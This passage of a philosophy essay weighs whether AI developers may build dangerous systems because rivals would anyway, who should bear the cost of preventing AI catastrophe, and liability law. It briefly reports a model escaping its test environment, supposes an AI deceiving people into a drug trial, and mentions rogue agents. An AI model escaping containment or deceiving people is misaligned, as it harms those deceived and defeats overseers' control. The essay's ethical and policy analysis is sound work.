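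AI risk could resemble either case. Suppose five companies each run an independent 2% risk of killing everyone. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If one company withdraws and nobody expands to replace it, the chance falls to 7.8%, which averts about 148 million expected deaths. But if only the first superintelligence matters and a rival is a week behind, withdrawing may barely reduce the risk.

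Refusing can also have side effects. Glover's scientist could look for more useful research instead, which the other applicants might not do. His refusal might make colleagues think worse of weapons work, and he could campaign against it without seeming hypocritical. A leading AI company that closed because it feared causing human extinction would have far more influence than one scientist. Governments and its rivals' employees would find the danger harder to ignore.

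Glover admits that side effects don't always favour refusing. The scientist in his example might be obscure, with a large family and no other job prospects. A junior engineer whom an AI company could replace within a month is in much the same position. So for a consequentialist, the replaceability argument sometimes succeeds.

Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, argues that you can have a reason to refrain from an act even if the harm will happen anyway. If the harm can be avoided, you have a reason not to do something that brings it closer. For example, when a second company starts building a dangerous system, two companies have to change course to avert the danger instead of one. This may well explain why each company has a reason to stop, but it is less useful to a donor. If the second company makes a catastrophe more likely, the donor has already counted that in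 the expected deaths. If it doesn't, the people in danger gain nothing when that company alone stops.

### Two poisoners and one victim

Rosa and Karl each want Henry dead. Rosa poisons his tea, and he dies at five o'clock. Karl was waiting outside with the same poison and would have killed Henry at the same time if she hadn't. Rosa has murdered Henry, even though she left him no worse off than he would otherwise have been. If the third premise were true, she would have done nothing wrong, and neither would Karl if he had gone first.

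Parfit (1984) discusses a similar case in which X and Y shoot a man at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed him. On Parfit's definition, an act harms someone only if that person would have been better off without it, so neither X nor Y harms the man. But Parfit thinks it absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. He argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. For Parfit, the people responsible are the smallest group who could together have spared the victim by acting differently. Here that group is X and Y. It excludes uninvolved people because adding them would make the group larger than necessary.

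If several companies are building equally dangerous systems, the group includes every company that would have to stop for people to be safe. None of them is excused because the others are building such systems too. The principle is harder to apply to Rosa and Karl. Karl never poisons anybody, so it covers them only if his standing ready counts as one of the acts. A constraint on killing doesn't have this difficulty, because Rosa broke it when she poisoned Henry, whatever Karl was about to do.

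Replaceability can still reduce the harm that one person adds. If there was only a 90% chance that Karl would have killed Henry, Rosa raised Henry's chance of dying from 90% to 100%. She added a tenth of an expected death, but she is no less a murderer than if Karl had never existed. Now suppose a company launches a system with a 10% risk of killing all eight billion people, which amounts to 800 million expected deaths. If there was a 90% chance that a rival would otherwise have launched an equally dangerous system, the company adds only 80 million. The company can't justify the launch by pointing out that the other 720 million deaths were expected anyway, because a constraint concerns what the company does to people, and the company exposes them to the full 10% risk.

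Parfit describes a case in which killing a man is permissible because he is about to die anyway. X has tricked the man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save someone else's life, but only in a way that also kills the poisoned man at once, without pain. Parfit thinks that Y should do it and that X is the real murderer. A developer who expects AI to save many lives might claim to be like Y. But nothing can save the poisoned man, whereas a rival that plans to launch a dangerous system can still change its plans. Companies also can't all be in Y's position. If each builds only because the others will, each treats the others' decision to build as settled, even though its own conduct helps bring that decision about.

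### George the chemist and the careful developer

Bernard Williams's example of George the chemist, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973, with J. J. C. Smart), tests the stronger claim, that taking part makes things better. George is unemployed and has a family to support, and a colleague offers him a job researching chemical and biological weapons. He opposes these weapons, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and advance the research faster. Both his family and the world would apparently be better off if he accepted.

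Williams rejects the conclusion that George must take the job. George has built his life around certain convictions, and a theory that requires him to drop them whenever other people's plans make that the best option turns him into "a channel between the input of everyone's projects" and the best result. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity. He doesn't think integrity always decides what someone should do. In another case, soldiers are about to shoot 20 captives but will free 19 if a visitor called Jim shoots one himself. Williams supposes the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot.

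Glover worries that people who refuse on such grounds protect their own moral purity but leave other people worse off. He admires the kind of character that makes someone refuse, but thinks we can admire it and still believe the decision was wrong.

Even if Williams is right about George, his argument doesn't show that AI developers act wrongly. It justifies refusal by an engineer who can't in good conscience work on dangerous systems. But an engineer who has spent a whole career trying to make AI safe may have deep convictions that favour joining a company. The case against a reckless launch therefore has to rest on how it affects the people it endangers, rather than on the developer's integrity.

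Suppose Rosa wants to save Henry. Karl's dose is certain to kill, but hers has only an 80% chance of killing, and Karl will leave if he sees that someone has already poisoned the tea. If Rosa can't warn Henry, spill the tea or stop Karl, poisoning Henry gives him a one in five chance of living. Henry would prefer her dose to Karl's. Rosa now has a serious justification, which she didn't have when the two doses were equally deadly. She would lose it if she could knock over the cup instead. A careful developer likewise has to show that building a dangerous system protects people better than anything else the company could do, such as researching safety without competing to build the most powerful models.

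Developers can point to some evidence that taking part changes how their rivals behave. In September 2026 Amodei promised independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic, including offices, badges and company laptops. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. The proposal was probably more persuasive from a competitor that had already committed to it than it would have been from an outside critic. It also matters who leads the race, because the leader decides what to do when something goes wrong. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, and moved resources to safety, whereas a less cautious leader might have kept training.

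Influence of this kind can also lower standards, as OpenAI's 2025 clause about adjusting its requirements shows. Another strong competitor also gives everyone else a reason to hurry. Suppose that without the careful company, the leading rival would launch a system with a 10% risk. With the careful company in the race, the rival rushes and its risk rises to 12%, but the careful company has a chance p of launching first, with a risk of 5%. The overall risk is then 5p + 12(1 − p) per cent, which is below 10% only if p is more than about 29%. The careful company's participation therefore cuts the risk to 9.2% if it has a 40% chance of launching first, but raises it to 10.6% if it has a 20% chance.

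A company can't easily defend building AI by saying that it improves its rivals' safety practices while also claiming that its participation makes no difference. If it has enough influence to improve those practices, it has enough to speed up the race, and its withdrawal might influence its rivals too.

### Alexander's test for a broken norm

Many people who fear AI still work for AI companies or support them. In *What Deontological Bars?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asks whether a moral rule forbids this. He describes a dispute between people who want to help the least irresponsible company win the race and people who want to pause or ban AI research. Each side suspects the other of crossing a "deontological bar", another name for a constraint.

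Alexander first considers the test of what would happen if everyone did the same. The test explains why nobody should assassinate elected leaders, since a country would collapse if everyone who thought a leader should be killed acted on that judgment. But it also implies that Ukraine should abolish its army, because war would end if every country did so. The result would be disastrous if Ukraine did so alone.

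He then tries the rule that you shouldn't be the first to break a norm that generally works. This lets Ukraine keep its army, because other countries already have armies. But it would also let him mislead his readers for a good cause, because plenty of people already spread mild misinformation online. His final version is that you shouldn't do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down so badly that you would be cooperating while your enemy defects. This still lets Ukraine keep its army, but it doesn't let a blogger spread misinformation, because other people's misinformation isn't directed at him and doesn't doom him if he stays honest.

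By this standard, Alexander finds it hard to see what bar remains against supporting an AI company. Any norm against it has collapsed, since the companies have tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. No rival group is holding back from supporting the worst companies either, so people who support the best ones aren't betraying such a group. He concludes that neither side in the dispute is currently crossing its bar.

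Alexander is troubled by a question someone asked on Twitter about whether you would become a concentration camp guard if you expected to get away with being only 90% as brutal as the average guard. He notices that his reasoning seems to permit taking the job. He thinks that to refuse it, you would have to act as if everyone would follow your rule while knowing that they won't, and that it would then be hard to explain why Ukraine may keep its army.

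The two cases differ in who gets hurt. Ukraine's army fights the country that broke the norm, whereas the guard brutalises prisoners who have broken no norm. When others break a norm, self-defence can justify dropping your restraint towards them, but you still owe everyone else what you owed them before. This would also explain why Alexander shouldn't mislead his readers. Most of the people an AI company endangers are in the prisoners' position, since they aren't its competitors. So the collapse of a norm among companies is a poor excuse for endangering the public. It may be a better excuse for an employee who only makes the company's systems safer, like someone who takes a job in the camp solely to smuggle in food.

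### What a bystander gains by stopping one developer

Suppose a neighbour locks Rosa in a cupboard before she can reach the tea, and Karl then poisons Henry. The neighbour has kept Rosa from committing murder, but Henry has still been wrongfully killed. If the extra weight of a wrongful death comes from what the victim suffers, as Lazar's account suggests, stopping Rosa has achieved nothing for Henry. The only remaining reason to stop her is to protect her moral record, and Segev doubts that strangers have such a reason.

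The result changes slightly if the replacement is nobody's fault. Suppose Karl doesn't exist, but a burst blood vessel would have killed Henry at five o'clock anyway. By stopping Rosa, the neighbour now prevents a wrong to Henry without extending his life, so her reason to stop Rosa has a weight of only k. If she could save a stranger from drowning instead, she should stop Rosa only if k is greater than 1, and surely she should save the stranger. But k could still be a small positive number, which would explain why she should stop Rosa if she has nothing more important to do.

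A donor who pays to stop one AI company is usually in the first situation, because the company that takes over will also be risking people's lives. A grant with a one in 10,000 chance of halting a launch that has a 1% risk of killing everyone averts 8,000 expected deaths if nobody would replace the company, as before. If there is a 90% chance of an equally dangerous replacement, it averts only 800. For the AI grant to match a pandemic grant that averts 8,000 natural deaths, k would have to be 9. So if others would replace a company, its wrongdoing gives a donor little reason to stop that company in particular.

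It matters less that a rival would build the same system if the rival would take longer to do so. If the rival needs another year, and safety research done in that year halves the risk, stopping the first company halves the danger even though the rival is certain to launch.

Donors can be replaceable too, and for them "someone else would do it anyway" is a good argument. Parfit imagines 100 trapped miners, whom any four people can save by standing on a platform. Three people are ready, and someone else will join them if you don't. You could save ten other people on your own. You should save the ten, because the miners will live without your help. Likewise, a donor who knows that someone else will fund the AI grant should fund the pandemic grant. The donor can reason this way because no constraint forbids leaving a rescue to someone else, whereas a constraint does forbid what Rosa does.

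### Why a limit on everyone is different

If a limit binds every developer, no competitor can take over the work of one that pauses. Suppose two companies are racing and the total risk is 10%. If one pauses alone, the other takes most of its business and the risk falls only to 9%. If both pause until their systems are safer, it falls to 2%. Yet each company may prefer to race whatever the other does, since it bears the full commercial cost of its own pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down".

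Parfit's solution is a conditional agreement, in which each party promises to do its share provided that everyone else promises too. Because the agreement takes effect only if all of them join, nobody risks being the only one to hold back or can leave it to the others. He also argues that someone who has made the best choice available to them alone may still have acted wrongly if they could have persuaded the whole group to do something better. So if a company builds AI only because its rivals will, it should be trying hard to get an agreement.

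Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed something of this kind on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a company would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the same measure a week earlier.

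Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI wants shared rules because cautious companies would otherwise fall behind. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". But it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's proposal, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

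Downes is right that the proposal doesn't yet limit anyone, and each gap would leave companies able to use the replaceability argument. A company that can't check on its rivals can still say that they are probably building the dangerous system anyway, and any company outside the agreement can build what those inside it don't. ABC News lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, and Amodei concedes that it would be difficult to get China to cooperate.

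If a limit were enforced, a company that broke it could also no longer claim that someone else would have launched the same system, because the other companies would be holding back. On Alexander's test, the norm would be working again, so the company that broke it would be the first to defect.

For a donor, this makes a limit worth supporting even when it is much less likely to succeed than an attempt to stop one company. In the earlier example, a one in 10,000 chance of stopping a company averted only 800 expected deaths, because a rival would probably take over. If a limit would remove the whole risk, a grant with a one in 100,000 chance of securing it would also avert 800. But if the limit left out one company capable of building the same system, the donor might only be paying to change which company launches it.

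## Who should bear the cost of preventing the risk?

The donor would pay for either grant. That seems reasonable for the pandemic grant, since a natural pandemic has no wrongdoer who could be made to pay instead. But AI companies create the risk that the AI grant would reduce, and the largest have far more money than most donors. If they are doing wrong, they should arguably pay for safety research, testing and delay themselves.

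In the ethics of self-defence, people are morally liable to a cost when others can impose it on them without wronging them. *In defense of no one*, by Bowen and Goodrich, adds that nobody owes a liable person compensation. An attacker, for example, is liable to the force that stops the attack. But if someone turns a trolley towards a person on a side track to save five others, that person is not liable to the harm. Turning the trolley may be right as the lesser evil, but it still wrongs that person, and somebody may owe compensation for it.

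Liability also affects who should bear a cost when several people could. In Bowen and Goodrich's example, Alma has wrongly chosen a policy that will use up resources later generations need. You can prevent the bad effects by throwing a bomb, which will injure either Alma or Bea, who is uninvolved. Surely you should aim so that it injures Alma, even though the amount of harm would be the same either way. By the same reasoning, if either an AI company or a charity could pay for a $1 million safety test, the company should pay.

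### What makes someone liable?

Philosophers disagree about whether liability comes from causing a threat, being responsible for it, or being to blame for it. *Material contribution, responsibility, and liability*, a reply to Helen Frowe's book *Defensive Killing* (2014), compares several people near a cart rolling downhill towards a woman called Vicky. Dirk pushed the cart. Ollie is sitting on the path, blocking her escape. Abel did nothing to endanger her, but he is next to a button that would raise a fence and stop the cart.

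If causing a threat is enough to make someone liable, Dirk is liable even if the wind blew him into the cart that endangers Vicky. Frowe thinks Vicky may kill an innocent Dirk to save her own life, but she doesn't think he is liable, because he wasn't responsible for the threat. To be responsible, he must have been able to avoid endangering her by taking on a burden he should have accepted. Anyone should accept a bruised finger to avoid making a stranger lose a leg, for example, but not the reverse. How much harm someone is liable to bear also depends on blame, so Vicky may do more to Dirk if he pushed the cart on purpose than if he was careless.

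An AI company that knows it is running a large risk is liable on all three views. Suppose that delaying a launch for a year would cost it $10 billion and cut the risk of killing everyone from 1% to 0.5%. The delay would avert 40 million expected deaths, at $250 each. If the risk were only 0.001%, halving it with the same delay would cost $250,000 per expected death averted, still far below the $6.5 million that Robinson and colleagues recommend for American regulators. It would be hard to argue that this asks too much of the company. But a delay can also hurt patients who are waiting for a cure, and they aren't liable, so imposing that harm on them requires a lesser-evil justification.

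The three views differ about a company with good grounds for thinking its system is safe. If causing the threat is enough for liability, the company is liable anyway. If liability requires responsibility, the company isn't liable until it learns of the danger. Ollie may have sat down without knowing about the cart, but once he sees it and stays where he is, he becomes responsible for the continuing threat to Vicky. Similarly, a company becomes responsible for a continuing threat if it discovers its system is dangerous and leaves it running.

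Inside a company, the executives who decide to launch are most like Dirk, and those who hide a bad test result are more to blame than those who misread it. An engineer's work leads to deaths only through other people's decisions, so the engineer poses an indirect threat, as Ollie does. Frowe holds that people who pose indirect threats must accept some real cost to avoid doing so, but not a high one. A junior engineer with a small part in the project can be asked to pass on a test result that the managers have missed, but giving up a career may be too much to ask.

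Investors profit from the company, but profiting from a wrong doesn't always create a duty to its victims. Barry and Wiens contrast two cases in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*. If Bill steals John's car and gives it to Susan, who doesn't know it's stolen, Susan should return it. But if Bill meets Susan in a café while sheltering from a terrorist's bomb, and they later grow rich as business partners, they owe the bomb's victims nothing extra. Barry and Wiens argue that the difference is whether keeping the benefit sustains the wrongful harm, as keeping John's car does.

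Someone who runs a restaurant beside an AI company's headquarters is like the business partners. An investor who funds the training of a dangerous system is more than a beneficiary, because they help to create the risk. A saver whose pension fund owns a few shares has contributed almost nothing to that risk. Making the company pay will still lower the value of the saver's pension, but this isn't unfair, since shareholders are entitled only to what remains after a company has met its obligations.

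Even a bystander may become liable, though Frowe denies this. According to the reply to her, if Abel knows he can save Vicky by pressing the button and doesn't bother, she may bruise his finger to save herself. If his delay makes the rescue more expensive, he should bear the additional cost. This shouldn't worry a donor who turns down the AI grant to fund work on pandemics, because the donor, unlike Abel, is trying to save other people instead.

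### When the company doesn't pay

If a liable company refuses to pay, we still need to ask what other people should do. The philosopher Liam Murphy holds that we need do only what would be our fair share if everyone else did theirs. On his view, donors need not contribute if preventing an AI catastrophe is entirely the developers' job. *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008) objects that people in desperate need shouldn't suffer for others' moral failings either, and that they would suffer much more without our help than we would by helping.

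David Miller takes a middle position in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*. A man on a beach sees a swimmer in trouble and alerts the lifeguard, who says he will finish his beer and sandwich first, so the man dives in himself. Miller thinks the lifeguard owed the swimmer a rescue as a matter of justice, whereas the man acts on a humanitarian duty. Doing nothing would be a moral failing on the man's part, but the swimmer couldn't claim that the man had wronged them. The man may force the lifeguard to go, if he can, and may demand that the lifeguard cover any costs of the rescue, but the lifeguard has no such rights against him.

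Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, thinks a person's duty to rescue grows, within limits, when others fail to do their part. Suppose three children are drowning. A strong swimmer could easily save two, but does nothing. A weaker swimmer, who should have needed to save only one, saves two with tremendous effort. Finley argues that the strong swimmer wrongs the child who drowns, the second child the weaker swimmer saves, and the exhausted rescuer, who had to do his share. If this is right, a company that neglects safety work wrongs both the people in danger and the donor who pays for that work.

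Two companies might each deny having added to the donor's burden. In another of Finley's cases, six children are drowning near three equally strong swimmers. One swimmer saves three children, the most she can manage, while the other two, Smith and Jones, save none. Smith says that if he alone had helped, she would still have needed to save three, and Jones says the same. In reply, Finley compares them to voters. Everyone who votes for the winner contributes to the victory, even if no single vote was decisive. Likewise, each company that skimps on safety contributes to the shortfall.

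L. J. Cohen worried that if conscientious people always do what others leave undone, they will tempt more people to do nothing. Finley answers that "expect" can mean either "predict" or "demand", so we can predict that a company will spend nothing on safety and still demand that it pay. The company still has its duty even if someone else will probably do the work. Finley concedes that this doesn't answer Cohen if the worry is only about how people will behave. A donor does have to worry about behavior, because a company may cut its safety budget once outsiders start paying.

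### A rescue with the culprit standing by

A developer's wrongdoing may strengthen a bystander's reason to stop the threat, but it also means that someone else should act first, which may weaken the complaint against a bystander who declines. A natural disease has no culprit who should act first. Governments may owe their citizens protection from disease, but they may also owe them protection from dangerous AI.

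Suppose Nadia is walking by a river when Leo slips in. Nobody else is near, so if she doesn't help, he has a clear complaint against her. Now suppose that Tom pushed Leo in for fun. Tom swims well, but he stays on the bank. If Nadia also does nothing, she can say that the rescue was Tom's job, and she may be right that he is most to blame. But if Tom isn't going to help, Leo depends on Nadia as much as he did in the first case.

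Miller's account implies that Leo has a right to Nadia's help when he slips, but perhaps only a humanitarian claim when Tom pushes him. This would be very hard to accept if Tom wanted Leo dead, because a victim shouldn't lose his right to other people's help just because his attacker is still there. Miller can avoid this result because he says a rescuer should regard people who wish the victims harm as obstacles, or possibly tools, rather than as people who share the duty. A murderous Tom's presence would then not weaken Leo's right to Nadia's help. A careless Tom is more like the lifeguard, and so are AI developers, who don't want anyone to die and may still respond to pressure.

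Even if Leo has less to complain about when Nadia doesn't dive in, her reason to do so can be just as strong, or stronger by k. His complaint concerns what she owes him and how much blame she deserves, but her reasons also depend on what will happen to him. Likewise, a donor who declines the AI grant may deserve less blame because the developers should have paid, but this doesn't make the grant less worth funding.

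It matters whether the culprit might still act. Suppose another person, Mara, has slipped in further downstream, and Nadia can reach only one of them. If there is a 30% chance that Tom will save Leo, going to Leo prevents only 0.7 expected deaths, while going to Mara prevents one. Nadia should then go to Leo only if 0.7(1 + k) is greater than 1, meaning k is above about 0.43. If Tom certainly won't help, any positive k favours Leo. So a donor needs to know how likely developers are to pay for the work themselves, as well as whether they ought to.

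### Using the law to move the cost

The law can make developers pay in several ways. Under negligence, an injured person has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care, so a careful company pays nothing. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of a dynamite blast that showers someone with rubble and a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off someone's hand. American law treats such activities as abnormally dangerous, and Weil wants it to treat the development of the most advanced AI the same way.

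Even a careful company chose its risky activity in the hope of profit, and under strict liability it loses only money. If it doesn't pay, the person it injured bears the loss. These points support strict liability, though it may seem harsh on the company, just as it seems harsh to hold Dirk liable when the wind blew him into the cart. Weil argues that strict liability also gives companies a reason to look for new safety methods, whereas negligence requires only well-established ones.

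Neither rule can make a company pay for a catastrophe. In an example from Noema, which published Weil's article, an AI system kills a million people. The compensation would bankrupt the company, so it would have no financial reason to care whether its system might kill two million instead. If everyone died, there would be no court to hear the case. Even before anyone dies, the expected cost is too large for a company to pay. At $6.5 million a life, a 1% risk of killing eight billion people has an expected cost of $520 trillion, several times the world's annual output.

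In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil proposes charging companies for this risk when their AI systems cause a smaller harm. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 in harm. Ordinary compensation would be $10 million. But the failure also shows that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected cost of $2 billion. Weil would have the court add punitive damages of $20 million per victim, so that the company pays for the risk it imposed on everyone else.

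American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they hesitate to award punitive damages that are a large multiple of the compensation. Here the punitive damages would be 200 times the compensation. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. Weil replies that regulators and philanthropists have to make similar estimates, and that a jury would at least have seen how the system failed.

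The proposal depends on smaller failures happening first. If only one in ten equally risky deployments led to a lawsuit, the award would have to be $20 billion for a company to face the full $2 billion in expectation. If a system were likely to behave well until it could kill everyone, the threat of damages would have little effect. Companies might also learn to prevent the embarrassing small failures without reducing the larger danger. Weil acknowledges this problem in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He wants damages to depend heavily on how closely the small failure is linked to the larger danger, so that a company gains most by fixing problems that could also cause a catastrophe.

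Mandatory insurance would make companies start paying for the risk when they deploy a system. Weil would require more coverage for more dangerous systems, and a company couldn't deploy unless it found an affordable policy or set aside enough of its own money. This gives a cautious insurer a say in the decision. But an insurer can go bankrupt too, so it has little reason to charge for losses beyond what it could pay. No insurer could cover the catastrophe itself, so the policy would have to cover punitive damages for near misses.

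Weil rejects the Price-Anderson Act (1957) as a model for AI. The Act required American nuclear power companies to buy insurance but limited their liability, leaving the public to bear losses above the limit. He argues that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, whereas nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. In terms of moral liability, a similar limit for AI would move the cost of the worst outcomes from the people who create the risk to people who don't.

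Even Weil's reforms would not cover every harm. He thinks no court could plausibly hold a company liable if it publishes a model, foreign laboratories learn from it, and another company then rushes out a dangerous system to stay ahead. Lawsuits are therefore a poor way to slow an AI race, and Weil accepts that other policies may be needed to do so.

### The law in 2026

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents settle whether the developer of a rogue AI agent or the business using it should pay. The main American hacking law also requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an agent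 acts on its own. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Weil's warning that an agent might do something a person would be taken to court for, while existing law holds nobody responsible.

Two proposals from October 2026 would fill part of this gap. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers civilly and criminally liable when they don't reasonably restrict how well their models can hack, a standard close to negligence. It would also cover the operators of AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, which is close to strict liability.

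Other measures act before anyone is hurt. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the laws California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A draft Senate bill would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Private citizens may have less power to intervene early. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports lawyers' doubts about whether anyone can sue to stop a catastrophe before it happens.

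### Paying, or making others pay

A donor may do more by getting developers to pay for safety research than by funding it directly. Suppose $1 million could fund either the research itself or a campaign with a 1% chance of securing a law that makes companies spend an additional $1 billion on research. If the companies' research is equally useful, the campaign is worth $10 million of research in expectation, ten times as much as the direct grant. But if companies choose projects that make their systems look safe, and each dollar is only a twentieth as useful, the campaign is worth just $500,000. It is also worth less if the companies would have spent some of the money anyway.

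Donors can use the same strategy against pandemics by persuading governments to spend more on vaccines, but then taxpayers pay, and they didn't create the disease. The AI campaign is fairer because the money comes from those who owe it. How many lives it can be expected to save still depends on its chance of success and on how the companies spend the money.

Besides running safety experiments, researchers can help make companies pay for the risks they create. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil invites them to estimate the risk of uninsurable harm so that juries can base punitive damages on it. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he also suggests putting part of those damages into an AI safety fund, which could pay for work that donors now support.

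If a dangerous launch is a year away and a new law would take three, the donor may have to pay for the research now as well as press for the law. The donor is right to demand action from those responsible for preventing the harm, but people could be hurt before they act.

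## Is there a duty to resist unjustly imposed risk?

A donor who helps to hold AI companies to account may have a reason to do so besides the lives it could save. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argued that everyone has a natural duty of justice. He called it natural because we have it whether or not we have promised anything. Where just institutions exist and apply to us, he argued, we must comply with them and do our share to support them, for example by serving on a jury. Where they are missing, we must help to establish them, such as a fair court in a town that lacks one, provided that this isn't too great a burden on us.

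Philosophers have often used this duty to explain why people should obey the law. Candice Delmas argues in *A Duty to Resist* (2018) that it can also require people to resist injustice, sometimes by breaking the law. If we owe institutions our support because they are just, we don't fulfil that duty by going along with them when they are unjust. On this view, Americans who disapproved of racial segregation but did nothing about it failed in a duty. Delmas thinks the duty can arise even in a broadly legitimate democracy, for instance when a legislature neglects a serious problem or wrongs people in other countries.

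### A complaint about who decides

Suppose a village drinks from a single reservoir, and the landowner who controls it decides to treat the water with a new chemical that has a one in a million chance of poisoning everyone. The villagers may accept that the risk is tiny and still object that he had no right to decide for them. If the village had voted for the treatment, a villager who voted against it would face the same risk but would not have that complaint.

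The philosopher Philip Pettit has developed a political version of Maheshwari and Nyholm's idea of domination. He holds that people are free only if they share control over the power that others hold over them. On his view, a state that leaves some people at the mercy of others treats them unjustly, and the remedy is public control of that power.

This gives a bystander a different reason from the extra weight k. Suppose research cut a launch's risk from 1% to one in a million. The expected deaths would fall from 80 million to 8,000, and any extra weight attached to them would fall in proportion, but people could still complain that one company had decided for everybody. If a legitimate world body approved the launch at a risk of 1%, that complaint would disappear, but the expected deaths would still be 80 million. The complaint doesn't apply to a virus, because a virus makes no decisions.

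The complaint can't apply to every small risk, or people would need a public vote before everyday activities such as cooking. It is strongest when the possible harm is vast and permanent and nobody can opt out, but even then it isn't always urgent. A donor who let people die of malaria in order to give villagers a vote on a one-in-a-million danger would have misplaced priorities.

### Has the public authorised the risk?

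AI companies make many decisions like the landowner's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's approach as a middle way. He argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's own managers largely decide where the middle lies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. The journalist Jasper Jackson made a similar point about an OpenAI model called Astra 6.1. He thought scrapping it looked like a good decision, but not one that OpenAI should make.

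*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that President Trump has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, though he has expressed openness to more guardrails, and that Congress has stopped short of regulating the technology.

A defender of the companies can reply that this is all the authorisation they need. In a free society, people don't need special permission for lawful activity. Voters elected the president and the Congress that chose not to forbid it, and critics can't call a policy unjust merely because they lost the argument. Rawls thought that citizens of a nearly just society should normally comply even with unjust laws, within limits.

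This is a good reply to someone who wants to break the law, but a much weaker one to someone who sues, lobbies or votes, because that is how citizens change what their government permits. It also treats the absence of a law as a decision, when a legislature may have failed to reach one. J. B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, accuses the big technology companies of fighting "tooth and nail" against meaningful regulation. If he is right, they can hardly cite the lack of regulation as proof of the public's consent.

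American voters also cannot consent on behalf of the rest of humanity. In September 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, told the UN Security Council that the danger was a threat none of its members would choose (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). No member would choose the catastrophe itself, but at least one, the United States, has chosen to let its companies risk it, and most of the others have had little say.

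States are also trying to control this risk with existing law. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes California's suit over the Hugging Face attack and a motion in which Florida asks a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want to stop the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. If the courts grant such requests, just institutions were already partly in place, and Rawls's duty is to support them. But Florida's motion was still pending in November, and nobody yet knows whether laws written for ordinary businesses can control this risk.

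AI development is therefore subject to law, but the public has little tested power to stop a launch beforehand. If Congress debated the danger and then allowed development under a regulator with that power, this would resolve most of Americans' complaint about who decides, even if campaigners found the rules too lax. It would resolve much less of that complaint for people in other countries.

Natural harms can raise duties of justice too. A government that hides an outbreak to protect its tourist trade decides on its own that other people will bear a risk, just as the landowner does. A state that vaccinates the rich and neglects the poor also treats its citizens unjustly, though it didn't create the disease. Rawls's duty to help establish missing institutions supports a campaign for a fair health service as well as one for an AI regulator. The duty gives less direct support to buying mosquito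 nets or running safety experiments, however many lives they save. So it favours some kinds of work on each problem, but doesn't favour work on AI over work on disease in general.

### Lawsuits, public appeals and a bill

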